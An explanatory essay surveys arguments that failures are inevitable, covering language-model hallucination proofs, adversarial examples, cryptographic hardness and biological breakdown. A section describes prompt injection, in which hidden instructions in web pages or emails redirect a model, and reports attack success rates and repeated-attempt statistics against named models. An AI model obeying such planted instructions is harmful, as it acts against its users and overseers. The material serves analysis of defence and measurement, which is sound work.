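Van Rooij and colleagues stress that a computer must be able to sample the examples efficiently, which excludes some very strange sources. Guerzhoy answers that this requirement still allows sources that nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. The proof isn't easily repaired by pointing out that people sometimes carry out such functions with pencil and paper. A machine might learn the procedure if the records included their working, and without that working, its failure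 to learn would be weak evidence about human cognition. Guerzhoy concludes only that this argument doesn't rule out human-like AI, and doesn't claim to have shown that such AI is possible.

### A truth that every model gets wrong

Wallace's favourite comparison for mental disorder is a language model that fluently states falsehoods. The three main arguments that such models must state falsehoods rest on quite different premises.

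Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computer program that answers every question. They define the model as hallucinating if any of its answers differs from that of a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct answer to each question. Their proof uses diagonalisation and begins by listing all the models in a given class, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. The table shows the first three of each.

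| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers in bold, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. Every model in the class therefore makes at least one error. If questions can have more than two possible answers, the true answer to question 10 can differ from the answers of all the first ten models, the true answer to question 11 from those of all the first eleven, and so on. Model 3, for example, is then wrong about question 3 and every question after it, which is a stronger result.

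The proof is valid, but the "truth" in it is a list of answers chosen because the models don't give them. Applying the proof to chemistry, for example, would require showing that the facts of chemistry also differ from the models' answers in this way. Xu and colleagues say the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This argument has the same weakness that Guerzhoy found in the argument about human-like AI. It doesn't follow from a model getting some set of answers wrong that it will get the answers people need wrong.

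Some concrete tasks are impossible for any fast model. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. For strings of 100 letters, the list has more than $10^{30}$ entries, and no machine could print it. But it would be sensible for a model to reply that the list is too long, even though that answer wouldn't match the ground truth.

Xu and colleagues also accept two exceptions. A model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and their main theorem doesn't cover models that can consult databases or other tools. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the diagonal argument, objects to the first exception on the grounds that refusing to answer reveals that the model is incomplete. That is true, but an incomplete model can still be truthful.

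Suzuki and colleagues, whose reply appeared in the first section, prove that these errors can be made arbitrarily unlikely. Their proof uses a program that stores each question in its training data with an acceptable answer and returns a blank for any other question. With enough data, the program will have stored nearly every question short enough to be common.

The amount of data required is enormous. Suppose questions are written in an alphabet of 27 characters and only one in 200 is longer than 20 characters. By their formula, being 98 per cent sure of keeping the error rate below 2 per cent takes about $10^{34}$ examples. They also show that no method can do much better without assuming something about the questions and answers. Their theorem therefore doesn't describe real models any better than the one it answers, but it does show that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors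 people actually meet.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, quantify the error rate for arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their argument doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules.

I. J. Good's 1953 method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates how many such facts a model has missed. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, about a fifth of the facts in the next batch will be new. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many of the species on their list only once probably has plenty more to find.

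If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in text, it should give about a fifth of its probability to unseen facts. But it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. A new statement it generates about somebody's lunch will therefore almost certainly be false.

With $n$ documents in the training data, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

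$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{share seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; 300\,\frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{false statements}} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose a model trains on a million posts about lunch in which 200,000 facts appear only once, and there are a million possible false statements for each true one. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its hallucination rate is at least $0.2 - 0.0003 - 0.007$, or about 19 per cent. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the minimum falls to about 4 per cent.

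This is an error floor in the sense used earlier, but it applies only to a model that stays calibrated. Developers first train a model to predict text, which tends to make it calibrated, and then train it further to be useful. The second stage made GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. They also find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about things that appear often in the training data, such as the titles of well-known articles, so when models did, the cause was something else.

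The bound uses a simple model of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a "fact" is anything that the source of the documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that Wikipedia would not contain, even if the statement is true. The bound also assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods and that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. Real training data do contain falsehoods, which should increase hallucination, while a model that can find patterns in facts such as people's lunches will hallucinate less than the bound suggests.

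### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to other kinds of error. They compare writing a correct statement with the task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and the rest are errors picked at random, and a classifier has to sort them. Any language model can act as the classifier, by accepting a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a model that answers questions, they prove that

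$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{\text{valid answers per question}}{\text{wrong answers per question}} \;-\; \text{miscalibration}.$$

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If no classifier can sort such answers into valid and wrong with an error rate below 10 per cent, a calibrated model gets at least 19 per cent of its answers wrong.

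The birthday example also shows why the newer theory was needed. With only 364 false statements for each true one, the third term in Kalai and Vempala's bound is 0.82, so the bound guarantees no minimum error rate. The new version replaces that term with $2/364$. If 20 per cent of the facts in a billion training examples appear once, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 19 per cent for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method with an error rate barely above this, so the bound is close to the best possible.

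Linking errors to classification makes it easier to see which ones developers can remove. A trigram model, an old type of language model, predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should continue with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same predictions for both and must get at least half of these completions wrong. A model that uses more of the preceding words doesn't have this limitation.

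Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The first model's error came from a poor method, and a better method fixed it with some extra computation. Longer reasoning can't fix errors that come from missing facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

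But a model that lacks someone's birthday can output "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had just the first stage of training.

To explain why it persists afterwards, they look at the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to produce a model that guesses.

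Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is three points, so a model that is 60 per cent confident would lose 0.6 of a point on average by answering ($0.6 - 0.4 \times 3$) and should abstain. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the same model should answer.

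### A conflict inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the limit in how a model combines the knowledge in its parts. The paper treats the parts as bidders in an auction, competing to influence the answer, and lists four desirable properties. Each part should report its knowledge truthfully. The answer should carry no more confidence than the parts supplied. Every part with relevant knowledge should contribute, and the answer should be the best that this knowledge supports.

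Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the parts can guarantee all four when the parts compete over a fact they all hold. If the parts don't compete, the conflict goes away. A second version of the proof, for parts that give probabilities, applies when they disagree about the word that actually comes next. A third covers a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, and there the size of the conflict depends on how one divides the model into parts.

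The second version relies on Jensen's inequality. Suppose, for example, that one part gives the next word a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 1/8. Under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, their losses are 1 bit and 3 bits, an average of 2. Averaging their forecasts gives the word a probability of 5/16, for a loss of about 1.68 bits. This is 0.32 bits lower than the parts' average loss, and neither part supplied this extra confidence. If both had given the same probability, there would be no difference.

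In this example the unexplained confidence is an improvement, because the combined forecast gave the right word more weight than the parts' average score would suggest. Karpowicz says the theorem concerns excess confidence and doesn't show that any answer is false. The theorem therefore sets no minimum rate of false statements. Karpowicz calls hallucination a trade-off to manage where the conditions hold. This resembles Wallace's "inherent feature" but is a narrower claim because it names the conditions.

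### What the measurements show

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The firm then calculates how often the model answered wrongly instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a share of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

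The highest of these figures is almost fifteen times the lowest. The diagonal argument applies equally to all four models, so it can't explain the difference. Gaps in knowledge don't directly explain it either, because the measure covers only questions that the model got wrong or declined. The models differ in how they behave when they don't have the right answer.

A large part of this may depend on the confidence threshold a model must reach before it answers. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly. Its confidence is 99 per cent on 500 of them, 80 per cent on 200, 60 per cent on another 200 and 10 per cent on the last 100. The table shows what happens as its developer raises the threshold.

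| Answers only if | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 785 | 215 | 0 | 100% |
| More than 50% sure | 775 | 125 | 100 | 56% |
| More than 75% sure | 655 | 45 | 300 | 13% |
| More than 90% sure | 495 | 5 | 500 | 1% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, yet changing one setting moves the last column from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, a wider range than the one between Astra and Argon. Besides their thresholds, the real models differ in their knowledge, in how well they detect their own errors, and in how much effort the firm allowed them. But the two Gemini results show that a leading model can decline most of the questions it can't answer. So when other models guess at half of the questions they can't answer, many of those wrong answers probably result from choices in training and design.

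The measure can mislead anyone who wants to know how often a model is wrong overall. If one model gets 95 per cent of questions right and guesses at 59 per cent of the rest, it is wrong on about 3 per cent of all questions. A more cautious model that gets 50 per cent right and guesses at only 11 per cent of the rest is wrong on 5.5 per cent.

### The price of saying "I don't know"

In the table, raising the threshold for answering from 75 to 90 per cent prevents 40 wrong answers but also withholds 160 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the answers are for. A doctor checking a dose might accept losing four right answers to avoid one wrong one, while someone looking for story ideas would not.

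Declining to answer doesn't count as success either if the user needed an answer. In the example, the number of questions the model fails to answer correctly rises from 215 to 505 as it becomes more careful. It gives fewer false answers but leaves more questions unanswered. A missing answer is usually less harmful than a false one because the user knows to look elsewhere.

A model can often give a better answer than a flat refusal. Karpowicz imagines a user asking how trade talks between two countries ended, when the model has information that the talks took place but not about their result. Answering "I don't know" leaves out that information, and inventing a tariff cut misleads the user. The model could instead answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the outcome. This answer is true and uses all the information the model has, though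 the user may find it less satisfying than the invented one.

Avoiding all invalid statements may also limit how varied a model's output can be. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones, so the developer again has to choose between failures.

More knowledge reduces both kinds of failure. A model that can search the web will find many birthdays that weren't in its training data, though it will answer more slowly. It will still meet questions that no available source can settle, and Kalai and colleagues note that the usual tests reward guessing on those too. With fixed knowledge and computation, a model can't answer every question correctly. How many of the remaining questions it answers falsely depends largely on the threshold and on how well it can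 identify the questions it would get wrong.

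## Does an adversary make failure certain?

Suzuki and colleagues could make false answers as rare as they liked because they assumed that questions arrive with fixed probabilities, so the questions a model gets wrong stay rare. An adversary can ignore those probabilities. Noise hits a system's weak point only by accident, but an adversary searches for it and, after finding it, can attack it every time.

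Suppose a lane-keeping system misreads one pattern of road markings in a billion, and a car passes a thousand patterns a day. The car will meet the bad pattern by chance about once in 2,700 years. But someone who knows the pattern can paint it on a bend, and every car with that system will then go wrong there, even though the system is no worse than before.

How long the search takes depends on what each failed attempt reveals. A lock with nine dials of ten digits has a billion combinations, and the table shows how long a thief needs to open it.

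| What the thief does | Attempts, on average | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spins the dials at random | 1 billion | 32 years |
| Tries each combination once | 500 million | 16 years |
| Hears a click when a dial is right | 50 | 50 seconds |
| Already knows the combination | 1 | 1 second |

An adversary makes failure certain only if some input defeats the system and the adversary can find and deliver it. Sahai and Mitter's one-bit controller has no such input as long as no disturbance exceeds the permitted size. So the adversarial pressure that Wallace assumes does not by itself make failure certain.

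### A geometric argument that weak points are everywhere

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier may label a photograph of an ox correctly and then label an almost identical version "traffic light". Researchers proposed many defences, and others soon broke most of them. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked whether any defence could work.

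They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. In their simplest case, the points lie on a sphere of radius 1, so the squares of each point's coordinates add up to 1. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical coordinate is therefore about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. This means that nearly every point is very close to the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

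On an ordinary globe, the southern hemisphere and a strip reaching 0.1 of a radius north of the equator together cover 55 per cent of the surface. In $n$ dimensions, a hemisphere with a strip of width $\epsilon$ covers at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

of the sphere. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 99.6 per cent.

The same holds for regions of any shape. If a region covers at least half the sphere, the region and a border around it together cover at least as much as a hemisphere with a border of the same width. Shafahi and colleagues use this to argue as follows:

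1. Choose a label, such as "cat", that the classifier gives to no more than half of the sphere.
2. The points with other labels then cover at least half, so at least 99.6 per cent of the sphere is within 0.1 of one of them.
3. If cat pictures are spread evenly over the sphere, at least 99.6 per cent of them are either mislabelled already or within 0.1 of a point that the classifier doesn't label "cat".

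The argument applies to every classifier, but it depends on how the pictures are spread. If cat pictures are up to ten times as dense in some places as they would be if spread evenly, the guaranteed share falls to 95.8 per cent. If they are 236 times as dense, the theorem guarantees nothing for changes of this size. Real photographs are highly concentrated, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and almost every random combination of pixels looks like static.

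The definition of an adversarial example is also broad, because it counts any nearby point with a different label, even if that label is correct. If cats filled one hemisphere and dogs the other, even a perfect classifier would have adversarial examples almost everywhere, because a small change would turn most cats into real dogs.

Shafahi and colleagues also checked whether having more dimensions in itself makes classifiers easier to fool. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. Doubling the height and width quadruples the number of dimensions, but they prove that it also doubles the change needed to fool every classifier. The size of the image, as they measure it, doubles as well, so classifiers for the enlarged digits are no easier to fool in principle. Small colour photographs have about as many dimensions as the doubled digits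 (3,072 against 3,136), but classifiers for them were much easier to fool. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" lists several ways to escape its theorems, one of which is to let the classifier answer "don't know". As with language models, this exchanges one kind of failure for another, because an adversary can then push ordinary images into the "don't know" region. The paper concludes that the question in its title is "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the adversary's strength and how one measures a change.

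### Real images leave a gap

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (2019) objects that such arguments fail if natural images lie far from the boundary of their class. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four standard image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

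| Images | Largest change in typical tests | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures for the last two collections leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

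A perfect defence is possible if the classes are separated by more than twice the change the adversary is allowed to make. Suppose every cat picture is more than $2r$ from every dog picture, and the classifier labels each input by the nearer class. If the adversary changes a cat picture by at most $r$, the result is still within $r$ of a cat and more than $r$ from every dog, so the label stays the same. This doesn't contradict the geometric argument, which applies to classes spread widely over the space.

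But defining this classifier requires knowing where every possible cat and dog picture lies, while a real classifier is trained only on examples. Yang and colleagues also measured distances only within these collections, and an unusual dog elsewhere might look more like a cat. The guarantee also doesn't cover an opponent who can make larger changes. Still, the result shows that the geometry doesn't make failure inevitable for these images and these small changes.

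### A robust classifier can be too hard to find

The classifiers trained in practice fell well short of this ideal. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods did much better on the training images than on new ones, and that dropout, a standard technique for reducing this gap, helped. They concluded that the methods, not the task, caused the loss of accuracy. Four years later, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) still described the main difficulty as learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stressed how much training data this takes.

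In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) give four possible explanations for why classifiers are vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right method yet. People recognise slightly altered pictures without much trouble, which suggests that robust classifiers exist. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about the data, a fairly small number of examples is enough to find a robust classifier if one exists, though the search may take exponentially long.

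A task with two classes of points was constructed to show that computation can be the obstacle. The classes look like the same random noise in most directions but are far apart in a few hidden ones. A classifier that used the hidden directions would withstand large changes to the points. A straight boundary also separates the classes and is easy to learn, but small changes defeat it.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that no efficient method that works only from averages over the data can learn a robust classifier for this task. Most standard methods work this way, including the gradient descent that developers use to train neural networks. The published version, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2019), adds a similar result that depends on a cryptographic assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes tasks for which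 robust classifiers exist but all take too long to run.

These proofs show that the vulnerability is inherent for a defender with a fixed amount of computing time. But they have the same weakness that Guerzhoy found in the proof about human-like AI. They concern tasks that mathematicians built to be hard, and nobody has shown that classifying photographs or sentences is hard in the same way.

### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

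For language models, the best-known adversarial problem is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older problem in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can eliminate SQL injection by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database then never runs. Language models don't distinguish data from commands, because they predict the next piece of text from everything before it.

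David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection. The December 2025 article recommends reducing its likelihood and impact, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to scams and describes it as unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The company aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, calling it an unsolved architectural problem.

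These are expert judgements about how current models work, not impossibility proofs, though some theorists argue from undecidability that nobody can fully secure an AI system. Fogel advises concentrating on containing attacks until models and the software that runs them can enforce firm boundaries between sources of text. On this view, prompt injection is inherent in a design that handles all text alike, and a different design might remove it.

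Meanwhile, the success rate of attacks has fallen sharply. In July 2026, Anthropic published tests in which attackers repeatedly targeted its models during realistic tasks. The table compares Claude Opus 4.8 with its successor, Claude Opus 5. Both models used extended reasoning and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: successful attempts | Opus 4.8: scenarios with a success | Opus 5: successful attempts | Opus 5: scenarios with a success |
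|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Using a computer | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

In the coding results, only about one attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5, but a third of the scenarios had at least one success in 200 attempts. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about two thirds of the scenarios would have had at least one success. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, and Opus 5 withstood all 200 attempts in the rest.

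An older model showed the same pattern on a different test. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would have been 99 per cent. Repeated attempts made success much more likely in both tests, but didn't guarantee it.

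With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but it doesn't prove the risk is zero. If attackers could succeed in 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty.

Developers also have trouble measuring further progress. Anthropic reports that its models have reached the top of most commonly used tests of robustness, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the same for OpenAI's models. A fixed list of known attacks can also make a model seem more robust than it is, because a real opponent will look for new ones. OpenAI has therefore trained a model to search for weaknesses, so that developers can fix them before release.

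Later models have continued to improve. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessors to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

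### Attackers have limits too

The correct key defeats the encryption on any message, so cryptographers rely on attackers being unable to find it. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about five trillion years on average, and a good cipher gives no sign that a guess is close. An input that defeats a system can therefore be certain to exist even though failure is unlikely.

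*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) applies this idea to classifiers. It constructs a task in which a classifier has many adversarial examples, but an attacker with limited computing power is much less likely to find one than an attacker with unlimited power. Like the task that Bubeck and colleagues built, this one is an existence proof and doesn't defend existing systems.

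Protection of this kind can weaken as attackers gain computing power or better software. The RSA cipher is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers factored a 512-bit number like this in 1999 and an 829-bit one in 2020. Standards bodies no longer recommend 1,024-bit keys, which were once common.

Defenders can respond by using longer keys. By the standard estimate for the best published method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as factoring the 1,024-bit one. A legitimate user needs only slightly more computing time for the longer key. But nobody has proved that factoring must be this hard, and a faster method or a large quantum computer would remove the defenders' advantage.

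Attackers who have to make many attempts also risk detection. In another of Anthropic's tests, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, and a defender notices one failed attempt in a hundred and then shuts the attacker out. The attacker would get through before the defender noticed about one time in six against Opus 5 and three times in four against GPT-5.6 Sol.

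This protection is weaker if an attacker can reach many targets at once. Anthropic points out that malicious text on one public page can affect any AI agent that reads it. If a million agents read the page and the text worked on 0.2 per cent of them, it would succeed about 2,000 times.

### Leaving nothing to find

An attacker can't find a failing input if none exists. Testing usually can't show that none exists, because a million random tests would probably miss a failure that affects one input in a billion. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, and a computer can check each step of it.

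Such proofs can take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Suppose engineers prove something more modest, that a program that opens image files can't crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size, provided the program does one thing at a time.

Within those limits, an adversary is no more likely than random noise to cause a memory crash. The proof guarantees nothing beyond them, so a program without memory errors can still give wrong answers, and it may fail on a longer input or on faulty hardware.

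A proof also requires an exact statement of what must not happen. "Never read outside this block of memory" is exact, but "never follow an instruction that the user wouldn't want" is too vague for a proof, so this approach can't yet eliminate prompt injection. Engineers can more easily prove things about the ordinary software around a model. For example, they can prove that a model reading strangers' emails has no access to the payment system, which limits the damage if someone deceives the model.

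### Weaknesses that defenders leave open

Attackers don't always look for the one weak point in a well-defended system, because many systems have obvious ones. SQL injection, which David C compares with prompt injection, is an example. These attacks were known in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. After a decade of data leaks, better methods and default settings made the attacks rare.

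A website loses nothing it needs by marking a visitor's text as data, so these failures were closer to bugs than to inherent failures, although good practice takes money and staff time. If more organisations adopted good practice, some attackers would give up and others would look for weaknesses that are harder to find. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build language models into most applications without accounting for prompt injection. This time there may be no complete fix.

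## Is breakdown built into bodies and minds?

Living things have dealt with noise, shortages and attackers for more than three billion years. In that time natural selection has been able to remove many defects that could be fixed without making something else worse, so the breakdowns that remain are good candidates for inherent failures. Some may not be inherent, because selection does little about harm that comes after an organism has reproduced, and it can't prepare organisms for new surroundings.

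### Why yeast cells oscillate

Glycolysis is the chain of reactions by which cells break down sugar to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. In some conditions, the levels of the molecules in this chain keep rising and falling instead of settling. *Biological Oscillators in Nanonetworks* traces the first report of this to Duysens and Amesz in 1957. In *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011) argued that the oscillation is a side effect of regulating ATP tightly with few enzymes and need not serve a purpose.

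To break down a molecule of glucose, a cell uses two ATP before it makes four. An enzyme early in the process, phosphofructokinase (PFK), slows down when ATP is plentiful and speeds up when it runs low. But speeding up uses more ATP at first, so the shortage gets worse before it gets better. If PFK reacts too strongly, too much sugar is already being broken down when the new ATP arrives. ATP then overshoots, PFK slows down too far, and the cycle starts again.

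The model has two variables, the amount of ATP and the amount of half-processed sugar. The steady state is stable only if

$$0 < h - a < \frac{k + g(1+q)}{q}.$$

Here $h$ is the strength of the feedback from ATP to PFK, and $a$ is how strongly the first reaction depends on ATP as an ingredient. The later reactions run at speed $k$, with their own feedback of strength $g$, and $q$ is the ATP invested for each ATP gained, which is 1 for glycolysis. If demand for ATP rises by a small fraction $\delta$, the ATP level settles lower by a fraction $\delta/(h-a)$. Stronger feedback therefore makes this drop smaller until $h - a$ reaches the upper limit, where oscillation begins.

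If $k = 3$ and $g = 0$, the limit is 3, so a 10 per cent rise in demand must lower ATP by more than 3.3 per cent for the cell to stay steady. A cell that doubled $k$ by making more of the later enzymes could reduce the drop to about 1.7 per cent, but producing them takes energy and materials. Chandra and colleagues used a relative of Bode's integral to show that the trade-off doesn't depend on the details of their model.

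The experimental support was modest. The experiments were described as initial, and the reported results were consistent with the conditions the theory identified as worst. *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* (2016) reports that the source of the oscillations is still debated, though the evidence points to a reaction involving PFK. It also cites work showing that oscillation helps cells keep a high ratio of ATP to ADP, the molecule left when ATP is spent. If so, the oscillation may be useful rather than a failure. In the model, a cell can also avoid oscillating, but it then has weaker feedback or must make more enzymes.

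### The double bind of ageing

Nelson and Masel (2017) go further in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, arguing that multicellular organisms must age. Cells accumulate damage that they pass on when they divide, including mutations, misfolded proteins and changes in how genes are switched on and off. Among bacteria, healthy cells outgrow damaged ones, so the population can last indefinitely. Competition can remove feeble cells from an animal's body too, but it also favours cells that stop working for the body and put all their resources into their own growth, as cancer cells do.

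The model gives each cell two traits, vigour ($v$) and cooperation ($c$). In a body of constant size, their averages change at each step by

$$\Delta \bar v = \frac{\alpha}{\bar f}\,\mathrm{cov}(v,f) - D_v, \qquad \Delta \bar c = \frac{\alpha}{\bar f}\,\mathrm{cov}(c,f) - D_c.$$

Here $f$ is a cell's competitiveness, with average $\bar f$, and $\alpha$ is the share of cells whose replacement depends on competitiveness. $D_v$ and $D_c$ are the average losses of vigour and cooperation from new damage. The covariance measures whether competitive cells tend to have more of a trait. It is positive for vigour, so competition can make up for the damage, but negative for cooperation, so competition adds to the loss. Vigour therefore falls if cells don't compete ($\alpha = 0$), and cooperation falls if they do.

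In the numerical version, each cell has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of losing its vigour and a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning cancerous. Without competition, half the cells have stopped working properly after about 690 steps. With competition, more cells work for longer, but then the cancerous ones take over. Competition alone could keep a body healthy forever if cells never turned cancerous. If each failure requires two mutations, the decline comes later but still happens. The organisms that do best have an intermediate level of competition. *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer* (Mahadevan, 2022) also describes an optimum that delays ageing but can't stop it.

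Some animals fit this picture well. In the adult roundworm *C. elegans*, body cells don't divide, and cancer occurs only in the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm. *Cancer as a disease of old age* reports that fruit flies age early when researchers disrupt competition between cells and live longer when they strengthen it. But it also reports that healthy cells in flies and mammals often eliminate neighbours with cancer-promoting mutations. Competition can therefore work against both problems for a while, though the double bind requires only that some cheating cells outcompete healthy ones.

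The result depends on assumptions about how cells go wrong, so Günter Wagner was too generous when he compared it to Gödel's theorems in mathematics and credited it with "law-like certainty" (commentary excerpted by Bownds, 2018, in *Forget about major life extension*). For the result to hold, most damage must affect either a cell's vigour or its cooperation, but not both. If damaged cells were usually both feeble and uncooperative, competition would remove the two problems together. Nelson and Masel think this happens in the thymus, where immune cells mature. Precursor cells degrade faster there than in the bone marrow, so new arrivals from the marrow can displace older cells that are worse in both respects. This works only while the marrow supplies sound cells, and the marrow's stem cells also degrade.

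### How long is "in the end"?

Mitteldorf (2017), in *In the press this week*, objected that a mathematical model can never prove something impossible, because nature may not follow its assumptions. A model can prove this if its assumptions hold, so the useful question is whether they do. Mitteldorf, who also builds models of ageing, doubts that mutations in body cells matter much and blames inflammation, loss of insulin sensitivity and shrinkage of the thymus. This objection only partly applies to Nelson and Masel, who count other inherited damage besides mutations. But they don't show that the process in their model causes the ageing people experience.

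Mitteldorf's best point is that the proof doesn't show how long decline takes. He puts the age of the Pando grove, a stand of genetically identical aspens in Utah, at 80,000 years. He and the biologist Gregory Fahy raised their objections in a letter to the journal, and Nelson and Masel replied that ageing was still inevitable. But they had already conceded the point about time in their original paper, where they wrote that the model shows only that decline is inevitable, not how large it is, and that protective mechanisms might slow ageing to negligible rates.

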